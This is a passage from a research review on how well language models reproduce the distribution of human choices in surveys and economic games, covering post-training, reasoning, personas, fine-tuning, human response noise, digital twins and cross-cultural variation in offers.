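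Sharpening can lower a correlation indirectly. If people accept one offer 55% of the time and another 95%, a model that almost always accepts both no longer reflects that difference. But a model with the right spread can also have a low correlation if it misjudges which offers people accept. In the games with several rounds, each decision followed its own history, so there was usually just one human choice per situation and no spread to match. The 213 wins are strong evidence that post-training makes models worse at tracking human behaviour in these games, but only indirect evidence that it makes their choices too uniform.

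*CogGym* avoids this ambiguity by reporting a model's fit to average human responses and its distance from the human distribution as separate scores.

### Does reasoning narrow choices further?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning leads to the same best answer in every run, the choices will be uniform even if the details of the reasoning differ. Reasoning could instead make choices more varied if a model weighs different considerations in different runs.

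In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025, since updated with newer models), 106 people named as many words beginning with F as they could in a minute. Each model played each person once, using a prompt that gave the person's age, education and the number of words they had named. Together, the people named 476 different words.

| Model | Different words with no or low reasoning | Different words with more reasoning |
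|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 137 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 77 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 139 | 158 |

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), reasoning made models' research ideas less varied and less like the human distribution in both comparisons. But in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted individuals' survey answers, reasoning raised the variance of Gemma 4's answers from 83% to 93% of the human level. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning had almost no effect on how well models described groups.

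Turning reasoning off does not undo the effects of training. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly, accuracy fell on many tasks, but the variety of the answers hardly changed.

A model also can't easily make a random choice by reasoning. It could pick a number and base its choice on that, but the number would itself have to be random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o was asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and answered 42 in 78% of calls. When 42 was forbidden, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

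### Larger models, newer models and consistency

Newer models often vary less, but not always. In the F-word task, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 149 different words and the newer Gemini 3 Pro produced 73. Among OpenAI's models, the number fell from 148 for GPT-3.5 to 73 for GPT-4.1, then rose to 158 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Qiu and colleagues excluded models that ignored the requested number of words, including Claude 4.6 Opus, so the comparison leaves out some of the newest ones. Combining answers from several models did not reach the variety of human answers, probably because the models' vocabularies overlapped heavily.

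Model size has different effects on how well models describe people and how well they behave like them. Hu and colleagues found that larger models state human distributions more accurately. But in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, the base models' median lead in correlation grew from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Larger models may contain more information about how people differ without their choices reflecting it.

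Developers also have good reason to want consistency. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the Think model on 93%, and few users would give up that accuracy to get more varied answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that consistency may take priority in newer models, although their data can't show what developers intended. The choice of how much to give in a dictator game has no correct answer, but consistency may carry over from tasks that have one. Some of the variety may also move into longer answers that set out several options, and a test that records a single choice would miss it.

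## Can a model be made to reproduce the human spread, and at what cost?

Fine-tuning on human answers brings a model's choices much closer to the human distribution. Changing the prompt or settings helps less and sometimes makes the match worse. Most of these methods are better at reproducing the overall share of people who make each choice than at predicting which person makes which choice. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other abilities.

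Matching how many people choose each answer is different from matching which people choose it. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans answer yes to a question, and a sample contains equal numbers of each. Three hypothetical models each answer the question once for every person in the sample.

| Model | Yes for Democrats | Yes for Republicans | Yes overall | Answers that match the person's own |
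|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 50% | 18% |

All three models match the overall shares exactly, so their total variation distance from the human distribution is zero. But model A's answers contain no information about who holds which view, and model C's reverse who holds which.

### Raising the temperature

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, which needs no new prompt or training. But this only brings the options' probabilities closer together and can't change their order. Suppose 70% of people choose option A over option B, while a model chooses A 10% of the time. As the temperature rises, the model's choices become more varied, but its share for A only approaches 50%. The model therefore still favours B, and the total variation distance between its choices and people's falls from 0.60 towards 0.20.

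Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, compared the option probabilities of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with human answers to American opinion surveys. The average Wasserstein distance between them was 0.22, and the best single temperature lowered it to 0.17. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, used questions from the same collection and found that giving every option equal probability produced a distance of 0.178. The two studies used different sets of questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the best temperature may have done little more than push the model towards an even split.

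Choosing a separate temperature for each question brought the distance down to 0.11. That required knowing the human answers to every question, and a researcher who already has those answers doesn't need the model. The temperature for a given question is also the same for every simulated person, so it adds no information about which people choose which answers.

### Personas and demographic prompts

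Personas at least give the model something to distinguish people by. The variance of a population's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between the average answers of different profiles + average variance within a profile

Giving a model different personas can reproduce the differences between groups of people, though the model can also exaggerate them. Differences among people with the same profile have to come from variation in the model's repeated answers for that profile, and this variation is usually too small.

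In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) found both flattening and exaggeration in recent models. They gave each model the age, sex, education, income, party and religion of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Each model predicted whether each person agreed that vaccines are safe (five options) and how confident the person was in federal oversight of vaccine safety (three options). For comparison, they fitted an ordered logit, a standard statistical model, to the same six characteristics and tested it on people left out of the fitting.

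| Predictor | Variance, safety (people = 100%) | Variance, oversight (people = 100%) | Wasserstein distance, safety | Wasserstein distance, oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 24% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 164% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 76% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Ordered logit | 71% | 83% | 0.16 | 0.08 |

GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, but 4% did. Its average error was 1.62 answer options for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. Gemini 3 Flash came close to the human variance on this question but predicted the wrong distribution of answers. It predicted the neutral answer for 1% of people, although 26% had chosen it.

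The personas did carry some information about individuals. Huang and Lee measured it with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.43, while the statistical model scored 0.34 on safety and 0.48 on oversight. The statistical model was clearly better in four of the six comparisons, though it had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers.

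Prompt changes that improved one measure sometimes worsened another. Changing where party appeared in the profile or using a formal survey style raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, but squared error also rose in eight of those 23. On the oversight question, formal prompts raised Claude's average kappa but moved its overall distribution further from the human one.

Suh and colleagues tried prompts that named only one characteristic, such as living in the South. With the best of three prompt formats, the distance between a model's answers and that group's real answers ranged from 0.138 for Llama 3 70B to 0.173 for Llama 2 7B. An even split had a distance of 0.178. With a different format, Llama 3 70B had a distance of 0.209, which is worse than an even split.

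Much richer descriptions seem to work better. *The AI interviewer* describes an experiment by Park and colleagues, who built simulated respondents from interviews with more than 1,000 people. The simulated respondents matched the interviewees' survey answers nearly as reliably as the interviewees matched their own answers two weeks later. The method reproduces each person's choices, but it requires interviewing everyone first.

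### Matching cooperation rates without personas

In some games, a model can approximate a population's choices without personas. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. Two players choose whether to cooperate, and the payoffs vary from game to game. Each model played every game 20 times at a temperature of 0.8.

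Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates correlated with the human rates at 0.89, compared with 0.79 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.70 for Mistral 7B and 0.78 for game theory's equilibrium predictions. Because there are only two options, the cooperation rate reflects the spread of choices as well as the average. But Llama's mean squared difference from the human rates was 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game.

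The result also depended on careful preparation. When the researchers just asked Llama for its choice, cooperation looked almost random. They rewrote the instructions several times, asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors. The human pattern became clear only after this last step. They already had the human results, so the real test will be the predictions they registered for 320 games that nobody has played yet.

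The human rates came from a mix of players, most of whom followed a consistent rule. The original experimenters classed 30% of players as envious (they cooperate only if that can't leave them behind the other player), 21% as pessimists, 20% as optimists and 17% as trustful players who always cooperate. The remaining 12% followed no clear rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, this implies that the trustful players and about half of the last group cooperate, or 23% in all. Twenty independent runs of Llama might also produce 23%, but a run that cooperates in one game won't necessarily cooperate in the next, as a trustful player would. Cera Palatsi and colleagues deliberately aimed to reproduce population patterns, not individuals.

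Even the match to the population can fail under other conditions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the open models tested did not show this drop.

### Asking for several answers at once

If a model states a distribution and ordinary software draws the samples, the results avoid the gap between the distribution the model can describe and the one its own answers follow. The samples are only as good as the model's information about the group, and they contain nothing about individuals within it. Showing the model examples may not help much. Suh and colleagues gave four open models five similar questions, along with the actual share of people who chose each answer. The models' stated distributions were still 0.166 to 0.186 from the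 human ones, about as far as an even split across the answers. These were older base models, and the required output format may have contributed to the errors.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling to counter the effects of raters' preference for typical text. It extends the idea to open-ended requests, which have no fixed list of options. The user asks the model for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and software then picks one according to those probabilities. A model asked for a single joke tends to give its most probable one, but a list has to include others.

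It is unclear how much the probabilities contribute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. With a limit of 50 answers, the plain request covered 90% of the possible answers for GPT-4o and 89% for Llama 8B, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 69% and 79%. Much of this difference came from where the instruction appeared. Verbalized sampling covered 84% and 90% when the instruction was in the user's message instead of the system prompt.

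Covering the range of human choices is also easier than matching how often people make each one. In the dictator game, a model could list five gifts that include every common choice and still assign the wrong frequency to each. To match the human frequencies, the model must already have information about people or acquire it through training.

### Training on shares and on individual choices

Suh and colleagues fine-tune a model on the published results of opinion surveys. For each question and group, they read the model's option probabilities q and compare them with the group's answer shares p. Training lowers the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Since the model can't change p, the same training results from the loss that Jo uses, the cross-entropy:

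loss = −(sum over options of p × log q)

Training on individual choices uses −log q for whichever option a person picked. Suppose 60 of 100 people in a group pick A and 40 pick B, and the prompt names only the group. Their losses add up to

−60 × log q(A) − 40 × log q(B)

which is 100 times the cross-entropy for shares of 60% and 40%. The two kinds of data therefore have the same best answer, q(A) = 60%. Training on the most common answer alone is different, because −log q(A) is lowest when the model always picks A.

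Individual data have an advantage only when the prompt includes information about the individual, such as earlier choices. The model can then learn a different probability for each person. If those probabilities are all correct, they average out to the correct population shares, but you can't work out each person's probability from the shares alone.

### Opinion surveys

Suh and colleagues built a training set called SubPOP from 3,229 questions in the Pew Research Center's American surveys, with answers to each from 22 groups defined by characteristics such as region, education and party. They tested the fine-tuned models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. The table shows average Wasserstein distances. An even split scores 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same people scores about 0.031.

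| Model | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Fine-tuning lowered the distance by 32% to 40% relative to the best prompt for each model. The abstract's figure of up to 46% appears to come from a comparison with a weaker prompt. The improvement carried over to questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution writes, and to groups that were not in the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29.

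The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B also learned something about which groups hold which views. Its predictions for one level of education were closer to the real answers of people at that level than to those of people with much more or less schooling. The original model showed no such pattern. But the training data contain no individuals, so the method can't distinguish between two members of the same group.

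Training on more data would help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues extrapolate from their results that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. Two other approaches save effort by using some results from the survey being predicted. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) reweights a set of prompted agents to fit a group's answers to some of the questions, then predicts the rest about as well as the SubPOP model. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) starts from the national shares for a question and learns only how each group differs from them.

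Jo tested whether matching in the 1-billion-parameter Llama carries over to new questions and topics. After training on 70% of the questions, the model's distance was 0.12 on those questions and 0.13 on new ones. That beats the best single temperature but not the temperatures chosen with knowledge of each answer. When Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others, matching improved in all but one combination. It improved most between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions.

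Open-ended answers were harder to reproduce. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books, with answers from 100 respondents. Fine-tuning lowered the total variation distance on new questions by only 0.07, to 0.67. Jo trained on just a tenth of the questions, so more training data might have lowered the distance further.

### Spectrum Tuning

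*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a much wider mix of more than 90 tasks, including opinions, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training text describes a task and lists several outputs in random order, often from the same person. The loss applies only to the outputs. Before the first output, the model has to spread its probability over everything the description allows, and can then narrow its predictions as it sees more outputs.

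The researchers tuned base models from three families and tested them on seven datasets that were not in the training data. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is always finite.

| Version (average of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B) | Divergence from target |
|---|---|
| Standard post-trained model | 0.228 |
| Base model | 0.083 |
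| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one, so most of its lead over the standard post-trained models comes from starting with a base model. Models trained this way also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers when given only a description, compared with about 50% for base models.

It improved predictions of individuals much less. When the models saw some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one, the tuned Gemma was right 42.6% of the time, the base model 42.1% and the standard post-trained model 40.4%. For Qwen, the figures were 44.3%, 41.1% and 40.6%.

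### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model that learns directly from individuals. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For each choice, its input is the instructions and everything the person has done so far, and the loss is −log q for what the person did next.

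Centaur's average loss on people it had not seen in training was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur also beat Llama on a new three-option gambling task and on logical reasoning, which was not in its training data.

This is good evidence that Centaur can use a person's record to predict their next choice. Simulating a person from scratch is harder, because the model has to build on its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also tested this, using a task that separates people who plan ahead from those who repeat rewarded choices. Centaur's runs included both types and mixtures of them, as human behaviour does. The researchers conclude that Centaur captures the distribution across the population, not only its average.

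Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They point out that a very crude model can predict choices well. In one task, option 1 gives a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gives one 20% of the time, and the two swap after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about a typical player in most rounds, but when it makes its own choices, it may never switch.

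Centaur had a similar weakness. It switched less clearly than the original Llama, and in some runs it did not switch at all. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not reproduce that pattern. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's average score on the same task, 54.1, was close to the human average of 52.8. Both findings can be true because players can earn similar scores in different ways.

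*Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) object that matching human behaviour doesn't show that Centaur works like a human mind. This objection matters for a theory of cognition but less for a simulator, which only has to behave like people.

### The same models on shares and on individuals

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models on both questions. Centaur ranked second at matching distributions but 18th at predicting individuals. In one task, models received a person's demographic details and predicted their answer to one item of a personality questionnaire. The last column covers nine tasks and gives the standard deviation of each model's predictions as a share of the human standard deviation.

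| Model | Correct answers | Wasserstein distance | Standard deviation (people = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur 70B | 24.7% | 0.43 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 0.75 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 0.73 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 0.88 | 63% |

Part of this reversal probably comes from how the models are scored. Accuracy favours models that always give the most likely answer, so Centaur's predictions may contain more information about individuals than its accuracy suggests. A log score on each person's answer would show whether they do, but the benchmark doesn't use one.

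Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. Fine-tuning improved the match with human distributions by 46% to 63% and predictions of individuals by 4% to 12%. They suggest that individual predictions improved less because they have to be right for each person, whereas everyone in a task shares the same distribution. Demographic details and a few earlier choices may not contain enough information to predict what each person will do.

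### What fine-tuning costs

Jo found that the side effects of fine-tuning depend on the training data in ways that are hard to predict. After training on opinion questions, the small Llama scored lower in nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its ordinary conversation showed no visible change. After training on *Family Feud*, its MMLU scores rose, but it cut off about one in three short stories, and its jokes were more varied than before but lacked punchlines. It had probably learned to stop early because all of its training answers were a few words long.

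Larger models may lose less general ability. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning had about the same general abilities as their base models, but were less capable than the standard post-trained versions and often failed to follow exact instructions, such as a limit of five words. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur maintained its performance on standard machine learning benchmarks. However, it answered 38% of Huang and colleagues' economics contest questions correctly, while Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, got 66% right.

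Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best answer fundamentally conflicts with matching a distribution. If so, developers might need separate models for the two jobs, or a way to combine them when a user makes a request.

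## How much of human disagreement is preference and how much is noise?

A distribution of human choices shows how many people chose each option, but not whether the same people would choose it again. Suppose half the people in one population always accept a certain gamble and half never do, while everyone in a second population decides by tossing a coin. Both populations split 50/50. If they face the gamble again, everyone in the first population repeats their choice, but only half of the second population does.

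A model that accepts the gamble in half of its runs matches both distributions. But it behaves like the coin-tossers, because each run is independent of the last. The two groups differ once decisions repeat, since after two offers half of the people with fixed choices have accepted at least once, compared with three quarters of the coin-tossers.

### Separating the two kinds of variation

Count acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, and suppose that person i accepts with probability pᵢ. Then

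total variance = variance of pᵢ across people + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance of pᵢ is the between-person variation, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the within-person variation. One answer per person reveals only the total. A second answer separates the two parts, because a person switches with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The within-person variance is therefore half the share of people who switch. (For amounts of money, it is half the average squared difference between a person's two answers.)

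| Population | Accept | Between-person variance | Within-person variance | Same choice when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always accept, half never do | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| Half accept 87% of the time, half 13% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 77% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |

This works only if people forget their first answer and don't change their minds in between. A longer gap makes them more likely to forget but also gives them more time to change their minds.

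Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated a question within the same survey, with similar questions in between, to avoid a long gap. Most of their questions asked respondents to choose between two invented candidates. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer, close to the middle row of the table. On a question that splits people evenly, that rate would mean 46% of the variance is within-person.

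Jenke and King tested four improved wordings of questions from a major American election survey, and none significantly changed how often people switched answers. In eight other experiments, they told respondents how likely each candidate was to be the better one for them, such as a three in four chance for candidate A, and then asked them to vote several times. The best strategy in that example is to choose A every time, but about half of the respondents did not choose consistently. Jenke and King conclude that randomness is intrinsic to human choice. However, some respondents may have split their votes on purpose, as a hedge.

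### Repeated gambles

Economists have long asked people to make the same choices between gambles more than once, because it is hard to test a theory of choice under risk without knowing how noisy the choices are. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people 100 such questions on two occasions to test whether newer theories described their choices better than expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. For many people, they could not show that several of the newer theories did better.

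Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had 155 people choose between 50 pairs of small gambles, four times each. Any two choices a person made from the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. That slightly overstates people's consistency, because the researchers had dropped 11 participants who too often picked a plainly worse gamble. Hey found 89.8% agreement in an earlier experiment with similar gambles, but compared only consecutive rounds.

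Keeping the gambles in the same order made no difference to how often people switched, so what they had just seen probably didn't cause the switches. People became more consistent with practice, but they didn't choose the gamble with the higher expected value more often. They also relied increasingly on simple rules of thumb, so their greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean their choices were well considered.

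Inconsistent choices can be deliberate rather than mistaken. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people some questions about lotteries three times in a row, after telling them that the questions would repeat. Even then, 71% of people varied their answer to at least one question, compared with 90% when the repeats were far apart. They did so almost exclusively when neither lottery was clearly better. Most of those who varied their answers said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge, and 29% of all participants paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin flip determine their choice.

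In a short follow-up about dividing money among participants, 42% also varied their answers to a question repeated three times. Agranov and Ortoleva can't rule out that people's tastes shift from moment to moment. But at least some of the variation in a person's answers seems to be a preference for mixing, which a model would have to reproduce to match what people want.

### Kindness or confusion?

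Repeating a task won't identify people who misunderstand it the same way every time. Public goods games are a good place to look for such people, because players may contribute to the common project out of either generosity or confusion.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate preference from noise by having 120 economics students play ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of five. Players had 60 tokens each round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to each of the five players if contributed. Each player therefore earned most by contributing nothing, although the group earned most if everyone contributed everything.

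A third of the students played this regular game. Another third received pay based on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the top earner to 65 cents for the bottom one. Under this scheme students had nothing to gain from cooperating, so Andreoni attributed any remaining contributions to confusion. The rest learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings, so he could measure the effect of knowing one's rank.

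| Version of the game | Tokens contributed | Players who contributed anything |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary earnings, rank shown | 23% | 57% |
| Payment by rank | 13% | 26% |

Kindness explained an average of 43% to 67% of the cases in which players contributed something, across all rounds. The range is wide because players contributed less often in the version that showed ranks than in the regular game, and that drop could reflect less kindness or less confusion. Confusion explained 81% of the cases in the first round but 14% in the last.

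In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban used a more direct test. They put 20 students in groups of four people and gave 32 others three computer partners each. The 32 knew that their partners were computers and that their own choices would not affect them. They still contributed 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups, which suggests that confusion accounts for about 54% of contributions. Contributions fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last among students with computer partners, and from 62% to 51% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban conclude that players' growing understanding can explain the whole decline in the human groups, whereas Andreoni had suspected that kind players gave up when others did not reciprocate.

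*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* found that most players seemed confused when their partners were computers. Contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs.

Others dispute how common confusion is. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made players pass a quiz first, and by their measure at most 4% then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of the players in one of the two studies still got a different question wrong, on whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute (it does not). They also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% wrongly answered a question like Wang, Li and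 colleagues' own. Estimates of confusion evidently depend on the question used to detect it, and a figure of "about half" applies only to particular instructions and rounds.

### The ceiling on predicting a person

If a person might answer the same question differently tomorrow, no model can be certain of today's answer. Suppose someone picks option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time. Always predicting A is the best strategy and is right 80% of the time. If the person answers twice, their two answers match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that copied their probabilities exactly would also match their answers 68% of the time. A model that always gives a person's most likely answer can therefore be more accurate than either a perfect imitation or the person's own earlier answer.

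Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 American adults and applied this kind of benchmark to the simulations. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method gave the person's own answer to questions from the General Social Survey.

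| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Claude with interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with the same information | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude's best result is 92% of people's own consistency, but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% without any knowledge of individuals. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that 75% baseline and people's own consistency a model closes. With all the information, Claude closes about two thirds of it.

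The true ceiling is probably above 79.5%. If every question had two options, it could be anywhere from 79.5% to about 88%. It would be 79.5% if 41% of people chose at random and the rest never changed their answers, and about 88% if everyone were equally inconsistent.

Economic games were harder to predict. Park and colleagues scaled all choices from 0 to 1. People's choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21 on average, while Claude's predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). Noise can't fully explain these errors, because people's two sets of choices had a correlation of 0.90, while the simulations' correlation with people was between 0.45 and 0.57.

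Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for testing digital twins, or simulations of particular people. They asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions and later repeated 88 of them. With partial credit for near misses, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Twins run on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7% and random guesses scored 59.2%, so the twins closed just over half of the gap between random guessing and people's consistency with themselves.

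Accuracy with partial credit can hide how poorly a model predicts differences between individuals. On a seven-point scale, an answer that is one point off still scores 83%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins from this dataset with their human counterparts in 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.20. Noise limits correlation too. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at R, no prediction can correlate above √R with a single answer. For 0.20 to be the ceiling, R would have to be 0.04, which would mean people's answers were almost pure noise.

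Across 12 behavioural studies, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also found that LLM digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and more detailed information about people did not reliably fix this.

### Should a model copy mistakes?

There is a good case against copying every human choice. Much of the confusion in public goods games disappears within a few rounds, so a model trained on first-round choices would learn a misunderstanding that the players soon corrected. Slips are also weak evidence of what a person values. Toubia and colleagues ask whether digital twins should be "improved" humans or should also reproduce people's errors and gaps in knowledge.

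Simulations used for forecasting need to reproduce people's errors. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% refused both times they were asked, but only 4% of their digital twins did. Even if every refusal was a mistake, a forecast of vaccine uptake based on the twins would be far too high. Similarly, a simulated public goods game without confused players would miss the decline in contributions that Houser and Kurzban attribute to learning.

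Even random errors can make a majority look smaller than it is. Suppose 60% of voters prefer candidate A, 40% prefer B, and each voter has a 13% chance of mistakenly choosing the other candidate. A then gets 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.13 = 57.4% of the vote. The errors cancel only if voters are evenly divided.

Adding random noise to a model would not reproduce mistakes that mostly go in one direction. In the public goods game, a confused player can only contribute too much, so confusion raises the average. Giving the model more information about people may not help either. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulations stayed too close to the choices that maximize earnings, even when they were given full interviews and survey answers.

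### What a benchmark must collect

Whether a choice is stable and whether the person would stand by it are separate questions.

| | Same choice when repeated | Different choice when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Person stands by it | Firm preference | Deliberate mixing |
| Person does not stand by it | Lasting misunderstanding | Slip |

A benchmark needs repeated answers from the same people, linked by person, to tell the columns apart. Two answers per person are enough to estimate within-person variance, but not to show who is inconsistent. A switching rate of 23% could mean that everyone is slightly inconsistent, to the same degree, or that 46% of people choose between two answers with equal probability each time and the rest never switch. If equal numbers of people lean each way, even three answers per person can't distinguish these cases. With four, 57% of people would give the same answer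 every time in the first case and 60% in the second. Because this difference is small, the study would also need many participants.

To separate the sources of disagreement, researchers can test whether people understand the task, explain it and let them revise their choice, or remove one motive, as Houser and Kurzban did by using computer partners. Offering people a coin flip can reveal whether they vary their choices deliberately. The benchmark should also report how many people dropped out between rounds, because those who stay may be more consistent. Small groups of annotators also add sampling error.

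Differences between a model's personas correspond to between-person variation, and differences between repeated runs of one persona correspond to within-person variation. Published comparisons often confuse the two. For example, GPT-5-mini's repeated answers had about 12% of the variation found among people with the same profile, but that human variation includes both lasting differences between people and each person's inconsistency. If half of it were inconsistency, the model would have 24% of the variation expected from one person, and none of the lasting differences between people who share a profile.

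## Which people should a model be compared with?

A human benchmark describes the people who took part in it, and other people often choose differently in the same task. A model that looks too generous compared with university students may look ordinary compared with older adults. So a claim that a model chooses "like people" is incomplete unless it specifies which people.

### The ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies

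Until the late 1990s, nearly all the subjects in economic games were university students. For *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered another player a share of a sum worth one or two days' local wages. In industrialized societies, the average offer is about 44% and the most common is 50%. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, and the most common offers from 15% to 50%.

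The team's longer report, *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005), slightly revised some of the averages. The table shows eight of the groups.

| Group | Pairs of players | Average offer | Most common offer (share of proposers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 57% | 50% (63%) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 40% (22%) |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | 117 | 44% | 50% (65%) |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 30% (33%) |
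| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 50% and 30% (not given) |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 29 | 27% | 20% (38%) |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 15% and 25% (not given) |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 15 | 25% | 25% (47%) |

The average offers of the Shona and the Au differed by only one percentage point, but about two thirds of Shona proposers offered 50%, while the most common offer among the Au was 30%. Tsimane responders accepted all 70 offers, although almost half were for 30% or less. Au responders rejected 8 of 30 offers, and turned down offers above 50% about as often as offers below it.

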